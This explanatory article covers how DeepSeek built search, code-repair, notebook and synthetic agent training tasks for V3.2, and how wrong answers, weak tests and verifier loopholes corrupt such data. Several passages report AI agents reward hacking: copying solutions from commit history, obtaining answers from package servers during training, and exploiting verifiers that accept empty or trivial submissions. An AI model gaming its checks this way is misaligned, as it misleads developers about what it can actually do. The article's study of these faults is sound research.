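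Li and colleagues summarise the rules of several closed models. They report that Anthropic requires developers to return the reasoning from the current series of tool calls, and that its servers remove the reasoning from older turns. This is close to V3.2's rule. OpenAI recommends carrying the reasoning forward. Google does not check whether developers return the reasoning from older turns of a Gemini conversation, but warns that results may get worse without it.

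Their summary describes DeepSeek's API as ignoring old reasoning, but since V4 that is true only when the model has not called tools. The other entries may therefore be simplified or out of date too.

OpenAI and Google also encrypt the reasoning they return, and Anthropic shows only a summary in plain text. DeepSeek returns its traces as readable text. Li and colleagues point out that services that route requests between companies often remove the reasoning when they switch a conversation to another company's model. An agent can then lose its old traces during a task, even if both companies recommend keeping them.

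## Training tasks built on real search engines, code repositories and notebooks

DeepSeek trained V3.2 as an agent on 85,267 tasks of four kinds. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, gives the number of each kind and the origin of their environments and prompts (a prompt is the text that sets the task):

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Synthesized |
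| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Extracted |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Extracted |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthesized | Synthesized |

In a real environment, the model uses tools that people also use, such as a web search service, coding tools or a Jupyter notebook. In a synthesized environment, a model wrote the tools and gathered the data they use. DeepSeek extracted some prompts from the internet and had models write the rest.

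DeepSeek's researchers report "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts", but the 1,827 environments hold only the general tasks, which make up about 5% of the prompts. The count excludes the tens of thousands of environments used for code tasks. 36% of the prompts came from internet sources and 95% of the tasks used real tools, although the researchers say they generated all this data.

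### How DeepSeek made the search questions

The search pipeline runs on V3.2 itself, presumably an earlier saved version of the model. It begins with rare entities, such as people, places and organisations that few web pages mention. The researchers don't explain this choice, but the likely reason is that a model can often answer questions about famous things from memory.

An agent with search tools explores each entity and writes a question with a reference answer. Depth and breadth settings control the exploration, probably by determining how many steps the agent moves away from the entity and how many directions it tries. For example, if the entity is a small observatory, the agent might find the founder's name, then a biography, and ask which school the observatory's founder attended.

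Several other agents then try to answer the question. They run on different checkpoints with different instructions, so their answers vary. A verifying agent, which can also search, checks the reference answer and all the candidate answers in several passes. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the reference answer is correct and every candidate answer can be shown to be wrong.

The reference answer has to be correct because a wrong one would penalise the model for correct answers during training. Requiring every candidate answer to be wrong removes the easy questions. It also removes many questions that have a second correct answer, because a question is rejected if any answering agent finds one.

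DeepSeek's own models could not yet answer the resulting questions. Some may be too hard to be useful, since reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success. Among the general tasks, DeepSeek kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The researchers describe no such filter for the search questions.

Selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks very hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and that the answering agents all fail on a fifth of the other 950. If DeepSeek only compared the candidate answers with the reference answers, it would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, and the faulty share would rise from 5% to 21%. If the verifying agent catches 40 of the 50, 10 faulty questions remain among 200,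 which only brings the share back to 5%.

The verifying agent may also miss some of the question-writing agent's errors, because both run on the same model and can find the same misleading page.

DeepSeek supplemented these questions with prompts from its existing training sets for helpfulness, keeping those where a search tool measurably improved the answer. These prompts have no single correct answer, so DeepSeek wrote rubrics, lists of criteria covering several aspects of quality, and had a language model score each response against them. It wanted to train the model for practical usefulness as well as factual accuracy. Scoring with a rubric doesn't rely on a reference answer that could be wrong, but the scoring model can still give a high score to a clear, well-organised answer that is false. The researchers don't say how many of these prompts they used or whether the 50,275 search tasks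 include them.

### Errors in search questions

The observatory question would be faulty if the founder had attended two schools, or if the biography belonged to someone else with the same name. If the question asked for the current director instead, the answer would go out of date when that person left.

Researchers have found all of these faults in other collections. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) rechecked questions from BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the writer and the actor turned out to be different people with the same name. Other questions had several valid answers.

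*FineVerify* (2026) examined 200 questions from the BrowseComp-Plus set with a method similar to DeepSeek's verifying agent. A model produced many candidate answers and checked each one against the evidence. People then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed errors in 10 questions (5%) that the earlier round of checking had missed. One question asked about a player's earlier team, but the player had been on several. The result suggests that checking every candidate, as DeepSeek did, is a good way to find additional correct answers.

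*SearchGym* (2026) audited the training questions used for an earlier search agent, Search-R1, to find out why training had become unstable and eventually collapsed. It found defects in 20.64% of the questions, mostly outdated answers. One question asks for the rank of India's economy without naming a year, and the expected answer is "seventh", so an agent that correctly gives the current rank is penalized. Another question is in Spanish, but only an English answer is accepted. DeepSeek's questions cover several languages, so they could have the same fault.

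DeepSeek probably has a smaller share of outdated answers than Search-R1. The Search-R1 answers date from before 2019, while DeepSeek's verifying agent could search the web when it checked each question. But an answer can still go out of date between that check and the training run, when the model searches the live web.

### From a GitHub issue to a training task

The code tasks come from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. An issue reports a fault or requests a feature, and a pull request proposes a change to the code, often with new tests. DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of issues and pull requests. It filtered them using simple rules and a language model's judgement, keeping pairs with a reasonable description of the problem, a related fix and tests that could check it. The fix from the pull request, called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

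An agent running V3.2 then built an environment for each pair. It installed the software the project depends on, resolved version conflicts and got the tests to run. This is slow work for people. Professional engineers built the environments for the benchmark described in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. DeepSeek's agent built them for projects in at least eight programming languages, with all test results in a standard format, JUnit, so that one program could read them.

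Most of the pairs never became tasks. If "millions" means only two million, about one pair in 80 ended up among the 24,667.

Before accepting an environment, DeepSeek ran the tests with and without the reference fix. Suppose a project has a function that calculates the average of a list of numbers. An issue reports that it crashes on an empty list and should return 0. The pull request fixes this and adds a test:

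| Test | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The average of 2 and 4 is 3 | Pass | Pass |
| The average of 5 alone is 5 | Pass | Pass |
| The average of an empty list is 0 | Fail | Pass |

DeepSeek accepts an environment if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and causes no passing test to fail. This environment qualifies because the fix makes the third test pass and breaks no others. DeepSeek would reject it if the fix broke the second test, or if the agent had installed the wrong version of a library and the third test failed before and after the fix.

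DeepSeek's researchers call the third kind of test "false-to-positive". The usual name is "fail-to-pass", which both Scale Labs and DeepSeek's own paper on its newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), use, so the wording in the V3.2 report is probably a slip. The wording is confusing because a false positive in this field is normally a wrong fix that passes the tests.

The report's other category, "pass-to-fail", consists of tests that stop passing, and DeepSeek requires that there be none. Other researchers usually express the same requirement by listing "pass-to-pass" tests, which must continue to pass.

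This check shows that the environment works and that the tests detect the fault. But the only fix it tests is the reference one, so it doesn't show whether the tests will give the right results for the fixes the model writes during training.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Suppose the pull request had moved the calculation into a new function called safe_average, which its test file loads by name, and that name didn't appear in the issue. A model that repaired the original function would fix the reported problem, but the test file would crash because it couldn't find safe_average.

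The task may still pass DeepSeek's check, because no test in the file runs without the reference fix and all of them pass with it. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls this "error2pass" and recommends removing such tasks, since they test whether a model can guess a hidden detail. The JUnit format can record crashes separately from ordinary failures, so DeepSeek could have removed these tasks too, but it doesn't say in its report whether it did.

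OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes real cases of this. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called get_annotation that the description never mentions. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues but the description covers only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

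OpenAI engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests accepted only a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description left out. Because of how the 138 were selected, the share of flawed tasks among all 500 is unknown. But the result supports the point about search questions, that a set of tasks chosen because models fail them can contain many broken ones.

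These flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI included it in the benchmark. DeepSeek used rules and a language model to filter its pairs.

Flaws like these are common because programmers write tests for another purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and were never meant to judge every possible solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a small case from SWE-Bench Pro in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

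*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks also built from public repositories and their issues. Of the tasks the researchers judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. Selecting original tasks by how often a model solved them gave no such gain, which suggests that filtering by difficulty is a poor substitute for checking the tests.

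The improvement is modest given such a high error rate, so models seem able to learn a good deal from flawed tasks. The researchers used language models as judges and left open whether the gain would hold at a larger scale, such as DeepSeek's.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Tests can also be too weak. In the averaging example, a model could make the function return 0 whenever an error occurs. All three tests would pass, so the model would get full reward in training. But the function would also return 0 for a list of words, where it used to report an error, and the programmer would no longer notice the mistake.

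*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why tests accept incorrect fixes. Sometimes the tests never run part of the code that the fix affects. In other cases they run it but check too little of what it does, so a superficially correct result passes.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a wrong fix can break something those files don't cover. DeepSeek's researchers don't specify whether they ran all of a project's tests or only some of them.

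*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured how often training tasks reward wrong fixes. The researchers wrote a plausible but wrong fix for each task, using only the issue. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30%), the wrong fix earned full reward. In another 1,233, the tests required behaviour that the issue didn't mention. After checking that the issue, tests and reference fix matched, the researchers kept 7,500 of 21,099 tasks and rewrote some of the issues. If DeepSeek's code tasks had the same rate of weak tests, about 7,400 of them could reward a wrong fix, though DeepSeek's filters may have done better or worse.

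Stricter tests catch more wrong fixes, but they can also reject correct ones. The SWE-ABS researchers wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Before that evaluation, the researchers had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference fix.

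Careful human work does not prevent all these faults either. People rewrote the task descriptions and checked the tests for SWE-Bench Pro, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Overly narrow tests seem to be a large part of the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes another revision of the benchmark, in which 75 of 102 corrected tasks had such tests.

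A model can also earn the reward without solving the task if the environment contains the answer. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes. DeepSeek's code tasks come from repositories with such histories, and the V3.2 report does not describe how the pipeline dealt with them.

### How DeepSeek changed the checks

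For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek added several checks to address these faults. One agent designs a coding task and the criteria for judging it. Another builds the environment and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Several different agents then attempt the task, and a separate inspection agent reads their attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for another check.

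The attempts are the most important addition because they show whether fixes other than the reference pass the tests, which V3.2's acceptance check could not do. DeepSeek also rechecks a task whenever it is used in a new training run, because each run produces new attempts to examine.

DeepSeek's researchers write that agents frequently tried to cheat during training, and that some obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages.

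The V3.2 researchers say their prompts for search, code and notebook tasks did not come from real user interactions. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also built coding tasks from work sessions by its employees and outside partners, keeping the complex ones and those the model did badly on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the improvement from post-training to better data and environments, since the researchers did not change the training algorithm. They don't publish an error rate for the tasks, so readers can't tell how much the new checks helped.

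### Notebook problems

For the code interpreter tasks, DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, logic and data science that require the model to run code. The model works in a Jupyter notebook, which runs pieces of code one at a time and keeps the results in memory for the next piece. In a sample prompt from the report's appendix, each run has a limit of 120 seconds.

The notebook lets the model calculate things that would be slow and unreliable to work out in text. To find how many numbers below a million have a certain property, the model can write a short loop to count them. It can also load a table of data and look at the first rows before deciding how to analyse it.

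DeepSeek took these problems from the internet, so a wrong answer at the source could end up in the training data. The researchers don't mention a verifying agent like the one for search, or explain how they compared the model's answers with the recorded ones.

A problem can also have more correct answers than its source recorded. If it asks for a two-digit number whose square ends in 76, the recorded answer might be 24. A program that accepts only 24 would reject 26, 74 and 76, which are also correct. The program may also treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers.

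These errors affected the data for *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The researchers needed mathematics problems with wrong answers and began with a set that others had prepared for this purpose, but they had to remove 16.4% of it because many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. For 9.0%, the recorded solution left out other valid answers, and the rest had problems with recognising equivalent answers.

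Reference answers for data problems may be worse. The same researchers cite earlier studies that found errors in more than half of the reference annotations in BIRD, a widely used collection in which a model turns a question into a database query. DeepSeek doesn't name the sources of its data science problems, so there is no reason to assume that its error rate was this high, but the studies show that even a widely used collection can have very poor reference answers.

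### What DeepSeek has not released

DeepSeek published V3.2's weights and code, but not the agent tasks, which include the search questions, repository environments and notebook problems. The agents' instructions and the scoring rubrics are also private. The report leaves out how many candidates each filter removed and how often people checked the results.

DeepSeek's technical documentation for the model, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, covers all the question-and-answer data from the later stage of training in just one paragraph. It says that the research team produced the data and that a small portion may be based on user input. This does not necessarily contradict the report, because the report's statement about user interactions concerns only the agent tasks.

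Other developers have been more open. *OpenSeeker* (2026) presents a search agent with its full training data. SWE-Gym's tasks are public, so researchers were able to audit them, and the auditors released their records so that others can check their judgements. Nobody outside DeepSeek can audit V3.2's tasks, so the error rates from other collections are the best available guide to how many of them were faulty.

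## Training tasks in fully synthetic environments

For its general tasks, such as planning a trip, DeepSeek had a model build the environment as well as the task.

Real services are hard to use for this kind of training. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many have no public interface for programs, and that reinforcement learning needs thousands of fast, reliable interactions with them. A language model can simulate a service's replies instead, but it can contradict itself, for instance by giving one hotel two prices, and every tool call requires another model run. DeepSeek's environments are programs backed by a database, so a hotel's price stays the same until something changes the data.

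### How an agent builds an environment

The builder is an agent with a sandbox, an isolated computer where it has a command line, a search tool and a database. It receives a category of task, such as planning a travel itinerary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes three steps:

1. The agent finds data on the internet or generates it, and stores it in the database. For travel, this would be cities, hotels, restaurants, prices and ratings.
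2. It writes a set of tools for the task, each as a function. One might return all the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task and two Python functions. The solution function produces an answer, and the verification function decides whether an answer is correct. If the verification function rejects the solution's answer, the agent changes one function or the other until they agree.

The agent then makes the task harder over several rounds and updates both functions each time. The first version might ask for any hotel in Hangzhou under 500 yuan. Later versions might add two restaurants, then two more cities, then a minimum rating. If no tool returns ratings, the agent writes a tool that does.

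The agent may generate data as well as look it up, so some of the hotels may not exist. This does little harm in training, since the right answer depends only on the database. It may even help, because a model that answers from memory will usually fail.

### Why the solution can use only the tools

The solution function may call the tools and do logic and arithmetic. It may not call other functions or read the database directly.

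The model in training will have only the tools, so DeepSeek requires the solution to work with them alone. If the database had a column of hotel prices but no tool returned it, a solution that read the database directly could still pick the cheapest hotel, and the agent would accept a task that a model could solve only by guessing. Under DeepSeek's rule, the solution would fail and the agent would have to add a tool for prices.

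The rule shows that the task can be solved through the tools. DeepSeek's researchers say it ensures that the task can only be solved that way, but for this to be true, DeepSeek also has to prevent the model from accessing the database directly during training.

The requirement seems very useful, judging by environments built without it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined unmodified web environments generated by a language model and found a workable sequence of steps for only 48.6% of the tasks. Rule-based checks removed simple structural errors but missed workflow faults that made tasks impossible. Running a solution from start to finish through the tools rules out such faults, at least along the route it took.

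### The trip-planning task

The researchers publish one task in full. A user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, from 1 to 3 October 2025, without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. Every place has to be in the city where the user stays that day. The second day has further conditions, which depend on the price of the hotel:

| Hotel on day two, per night | Lunch and dinner together | Restaurant ratings | Attraction ticket |
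|---|---|---|---|
| 800 CNY or more | Under 350 CNY | Both at least 4.0 | Under 120 CNY |
| 500–800 CNY | No limit | At least one 4.0 or higher | Under 180 CNY |
| 200–500 CNY | No limit | At least one 3.2 or higher | No limit |

The model can call 15 functions. Fourteen look up information, such as all the restaurants in a city or selected facts about one hotel, and the other submits the answer. The answer lists a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants for each day.

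Suppose an itinerary has a 900 CNY hotel on day two, so the first row applies. Lunch and dinner together cost 340 CNY, under the 350 CNY limit. The restaurants are rated 4.2 and 4.0, so both meet the 4.0 minimum. The ticket costs 110 CNY, under the 120 CNY limit. The itinerary passes if its cities and places also meet the general conditions.

If only the second rating changed, to 3.9, the itinerary would fail. It would pass again with a 700 CNY hotel, because the second row requires only one restaurant rated 4.0 or higher. Whether a restaurant is acceptable therefore depends on which hotel the model pairs it with.

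### Why a plan is harder to find than to check

DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. To check a trip plan, for example, a program compares the three cities, three hotels, three attractions and six restaurants with one another, looks up where each place is, and applies the conditions for day two. This takes about 40 simple comparisons.

The number of possible trips is enormous. The report does not give the size of its database, so the following figures are only an illustration. With ten cities, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose a different one for each day. If each city has ten hotels, ten attractions and ten restaurants, a day in one city allows 10 × 10 × 10 × 9 = 9,000 combinations, because dinner can't be at the same restaurant as lunch. The total is

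$$720 \times 9{,}000^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{14}.$$

A program that checked a million trips a second would need more than 16 years to go through them all.

A sensible solver, however, would need a real search only for the second day, because the first and third days have no spending conditions and places in different cities are normally different places. That search has 10 × 9,000 = 90,000 possibilities, which a computer can check in moments. The solver could also start with a hotel in the cheapest band, where a single restaurant rated 3.2 is enough.

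Collecting the data is probably much of the difficulty for a language model. The tools look up one city or one place at a time, and none filters by price or rating. In the illustration, listing every hotel, restaurant and attraction takes 30 calls. If the lists contain only names, looking up the details could take 300 more. The model also has to keep track of which conditions apply as it combines the results.

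### One success in 100 attempts

This procedure produced thousands of tasks. DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on them with reinforcement learning and kept only those where at least one of 100 attempts succeeded (a pass@100 above zero). That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 per environment. The researchers do not say how many tasks they removed.

The filter removes tasks with no successes for the model to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on synthetic tasks, and between 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks never produced a success during training. Some of those tasks were broken and others were probably too hard.

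If the model solves a task with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the task survives DeepSeek's filter with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

*Agent-World* (2026), a project from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used a much stricter filter. Its researchers kept a task only if an agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts. The chances of survival are very different:

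| Chance of success per attempt | Survives DeepSeek's filter | Survives Agent-World's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 81% |

DeepSeek's filter keeps nearly every task that the model can sometimes solve, including some that it solved by luck. If DeepSeek repeated the test, a task with a 1% success rate that passed the first time would fail 37% of the time. The formula also assumes a constant success rate. If DeepSeek took the 100 attempts from the training run, the model may have improved during them, in which case the table would understate the chance that tasks that were very hard at the start pass the filter.

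### Errors that the solution and the verifier share

Since the same agent writes the solution and the verification function, both can contain the same mistake. This could happen in several places in the trip task. A hotel at exactly 500 CNY belongs to two price bands with different conditions. "Starting from Hangzhou" could mean that the user spends the first day there, or only that they leave from there. If the agent assumes the first meaning, its solution begins in Hangzhou and passes a verification function that requires this. During training, a model that reasonably begins in Suzhou then gets no reward and no explanation. DeepSeek has not published its verification function, so how it treats these cases is unknown.

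The repair step can also turn a correct check into a wrong one. Suppose the solution pairs the 900 CNY hotel with restaurants rated 4.2 and 3.9, and the verification function rejects it. The agent should correct the solution, but it can instead change the check from "both restaurants" to "at least one". The procedure as described accepts either repair.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how well 19 language models write verifiers, which are programs that judge solutions to a task. Each model wrote verifiers for tasks from existing benchmarks, given each task's instructions and environment. The researchers ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Those written by DeepSeek's V4-Pro accepted 65.5% of valid solutions and rejected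 79.2% of invalid ones, the lowest rejection rate of the 19 models.

The figures for valid solutions probably overstate the problem in DeepSeek's tasks. In the records the researchers examined, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. DeepSeek's procedure would catch such a verifier because it requires the agent's own solution to pass. DeepSeek's agent also invents its tasks, so it can choose ones that are easy to check.

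But some verifiers in the study accepted the agent's own solution and were still wrong. One task involved a fault in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Two verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra rejected any change to the folder with the 3D charts, although the task allowed such changes. The agent's test fixes changed other files and passed, so the agent had no reason to suspect the rule. Each verifier then rejected all four valid fixes in the hidden set. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a verifier on different solutions that the task allows, though they did not measure how much this helps.

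Automatically written verifiers also accept failed attempts. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested them on three benchmarks for agents that operate phones and computers, and they accepted 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7% of failed attempts. A method that inspects the application before writing its checks reduced the 16.9% rate to 7.7%, but it gave a verdict on only 82% of the attempts. DeepSeek's procedure checks that the verifier accepts a supposedly correct answer, but the researchers don't describe testing whether it rejects wrong answers, such as the itinerary with the 3.9 rating.

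A verifier written without access to any solution is less likely to repeat a solution's mistakes, and so more likely to catch them. In *Veritas* (2026), the program that writes the verifier gets the task and the environment's starting state, but no reference answer or official tests. The verifier and the solution can still rely on the same misreading of an ambiguous sentence, and when they disagree, someone has to work out which is right.

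Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, instead derive a task's instructions, environment, solution and verifier from one source. They call it "artifact drift" when these four components disagree about what the task requires. An expert and an engineer first describe a business process, such as ordering parts, as a set of mathematical constraints. A solver, a conventional program for such problems, finds the best possible answer, and fixed code then produces the four components.

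This gives a correct answer without relying on a language model to find it. But if the constraints misrepresent the business process, all four parts will contain the same mistake. The method also needed ten specialists, who spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews for a set of 300 tasks, while DeepSeek's agent needs only the name of a category. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses both approaches, with 2,454 tasks based on the output of a real solver and 1,848 that a language model solved and checked.

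### Loopholes

A loophole lets the model satisfy the verifier without doing the task. In the trip example, a verification function might check the submitted days one at a time and reject the plan at the first broken condition. It would then accept an empty list, because there are no days to check. The agent's own solution would never reveal this loophole, because it always contains three full days.

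τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, had a similar problem. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that an agent doing nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks because the verifier accepts empty responses.

The pass@100 filter doesn't screen out tasks with loopholes, since it counts a success through a loophole like any other. Among very hard tasks, it even keeps a larger share of the faulty ones than of the sound ones. If the model solves each of 400 tasks legitimately in 0.1% of attempts, and 20 of them also have a loophole that it finds in 5% of attempts, about 36 of the 380 sound tasks pass, along with practically all of the 20 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to more than a third. A loophole this rare would get a task through Agent-World's filter only about 2% of the time, but one that the model finds in most attempts would get a task through both filters.

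In Yin and colleagues' study, the verifiers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of solutions designed to cheat them, depending on the model that wrote them. Even a loophole that a model rarely finds can matter in training, because each success makes the model more likely to use it again.

Some checks for loopholes take little effort. Rana and Ivanov ran an agent that does nothing on all 300 of their tasks and confirmed that it always scored zero. They also submitted the solver's answer to each task and confirmed that it received full marks. They flag any attempt that meets all the conditions and beats the solver's best answer, which should be impossible unless the constraints or the verifier contain an error. The V3.2 report describes only an equivalent of the second check, in which the agent's solution has to pass.

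### Three pipelines from 2026

Three groups published details of similar systems in 2026. In all three, language models write the tools as code.

| Pipeline | Environments | Tools in each | Tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | 15 in the published example | 4,417 | A verification function |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | 19 on average | About 7,000 | Several functions, with partial credit |
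| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 35 on average | 10,000 | Code and a language model together |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | 10 on average | 5,000 used in reinforcement learning | A verification script, or a language model with a rubric |

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort into testing the tools. One agent, which cannot see the code, sends 100 calls to each environment. Some are deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that does not exist. A second agent reads the code and judges whether the environment responded correctly. The researchers discard any environment that scores below 85%. These calls test far more behaviour than DeepSeek's solution function, which uses only the tools it needs.

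EnvScaler scores an attempt by breaking the task into a list of conditions and having a model write a function to check each one. The reward is the share of conditions that hold at the end. A model that books the right hotel on the wrong date still gets some credit, which makes learning easier when full success is rare. However, EnvScaler describes no reference solution, so nothing confirms that a given task can be solved or that a correct result would pass every check.

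Wang and colleagues found signs of this weakness when they had two language models inspect a sample of environments. The models judged that faults blocked 57.1% and 46.8% of EnvScaler's tasks, compared with 14.0% and 11.5% of Wang and colleagues' own. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system and relies on models as judges, but both models found a large difference, which is consistent with the lack of a solution check.

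Agent World Model builds environments in the opposite order from DeepSeek. A model first writes ten tasks for each scenario, then designs a database and tools to support them. The system runs each piece of generated code, and if it crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the databases and programs worked on the first attempt.

Code that runs can still have bugs, and the two judges found at least one in 74% and 83% of the sampled environments, respectively. Many of the bugs affected only unusual cases, such as a missing value, so most tasks remained usable. About 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error. DeepSeek's filter would remove most tasks that such bugs make impossible, because no attempt could succeed without a loophole, but it would not remove tasks that bugs only make harder.

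When a result is doubtful, DeepSeek's verification function still determines the outcome, while Wang and colleagues leave the decision to a language model. This judge reads what the agent did, along with the output of code that compares the database before and after the attempt. It can notice, for example, that a tool failed and that the agent was not to blame. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 65.9 on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, compared with 60.0 when code alone gave the reward and 55.5 when a language model judged without the code's results.

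These figures suggest that a verification function on its own can be too rigid when the environment has bugs. But a function normally gives the same verdict every time, while a model acting as a judge is less consistent. When models judged the same 100 attempts five times each, GPT-5.1 gave conflicting verdicts on 9.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and an open Qwen model on 23.7%.

Agent-World describes the closest published match to DeepSeek's method. For some of its tasks, a model writes a difficult request and a Python program that uses the tools to solve it. The model repairs the program until it runs. A model then receives the request, the program and its answer, and writes the verification script. Because the model writes the script with access to the solution, a mistake in the solution can easily carry over into the script, as in DeepSeek's procedure.

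Its check on individual tools is also fairly loose. A tool must pass more than half of the tests that an agent wrote for it, so a tool that fails four tests out of ten stays in. Requiring two successes in five attempts partly makes up for this. Yet when the researchers gave the finished tasks to a strong model, it solved most of them only once in ten attempts. That is surprising after such a strict filter, unless the researchers later made the tasks harder or used a better agent for the filter.

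DeepSeek has since begun to train its models to construct tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the researchers reward the model for tasks that are both difficult and correct, and repeat this over several rounds. They describe its ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect". The reward for correctness is essential because a model rewarded only for difficulty could write unsolvable tasks with broken verifiers.

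### Requests that cannot be met

Real users sometimes ask for things that aren't possible. A traveller might want a hotel under 200 CNY in a city where the cheapest costs 300. The agent should say so and perhaps suggest an alternative.

DeepSeek's general tasks probably don't teach a model to recognize when a request is impossible. Every task has a solution that passes its verification function, and the researchers kept only tasks that V3.2 had passed at least once. A model trained on them might learn that an acceptable answer always exists and that it should keep searching or submit something close. This is an inference from the procedure, and no one has measured it in V3.2. The agent that wrote the tasks could have included some where the correct answer is that no plan exists, though the researchers mention none, and V3.2's other training data may include impossible requests.

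Evidence from similar systems is mixed. Song and colleagues tested their models on conversations in which the agent lacks a function it needs and must turn to the user. After learning from recorded examples in the synthetic environments, Qwen3-8B scored 33.0%, compared with 33.5% before. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the absence of such cases from the training data. But the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 20.0% to 24.0% with the same kind of training, and to 34.0% after reinforcement learning, so the missing cases can't be the whole explanation.

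Wang and colleagues left out situations where the agent should refuse, and their training penalised replies without a properly formatted tool call. On the part of BFCL that tests whether a model avoids unfounded tool calls, their 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, while the scores of the 4-billion and 14-billion models changed by less than half a point. They suspect the formatting penalty caused the drop, which is a separate issue from the choice of tasks.

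A developer who wanted to add impossible requests would need to know that they are impossible, and 100 failed attempts don't prove that. A solver sometimes can, and the status that AgentOmnia's solver returns with its answer could be used to label such tasks. But a solver may run out of time before it proves anything, as happened with 457 of the 732 candidate tasks that Rana and Ivanov discarded as infeasible.

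The verifier would also have to check the agent's reply, because if the right outcome is to book nothing, checking only the database wouldn't distinguish an agent that explains the problem from one that does nothing.

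## From first examples to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Before DeepSeek could train on its 85,000 tasks, it needed a model that at least occasionally reasoned, called a tool, read the result and reasoned again.

### Getting the model to use tools while it reasons

DeepSeek's examples showed reasoning or tool use but not both, so its researchers combined the two with a system prompt, in a step they call the cold start. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* they illustrate it with a small programming exercise, swapping every two neighbouring items in a linked list, under three different prompts:

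| Type of example | Instructions in the system prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Reason first, between a pair of tags, then give a correct Python program | A reasoning trace, then the answer |
| Tools only | Use a Python interpreter for internal work, in a fixed call format | Several tool calls, then the answer |
| Both | Call the interpreter during the reasoning, at most 20 times, then present the solution | Reasoning mixed with tool calls, then the answer |

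Under the combined prompt, the model should also call Python early, run code rather than work things out in words, and keep its reasoning short. It must not call tools in its final solution. The researchers don't explain the limit of 20 executions, but it probably stops an attempt from looping until the context window is full.

DeepSeek assumed that the model followed instructions well enough to combine two skills it had learned under separate prompts. The paper reports that the model occasionally did so, but not reliably, and gives no success rate.

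Reinforcement learning could begin with a model that succeeded only occasionally. If one attempt in twenty combines reasoning and tools well and solves the task, training makes that pattern more common in the next round of attempts.

In the sample response, all the tool calls are inside one reasoning trace. The released model has to close its trace before each call, so DeepSeek either changed the format later or simplified the example.

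### Training specialists first

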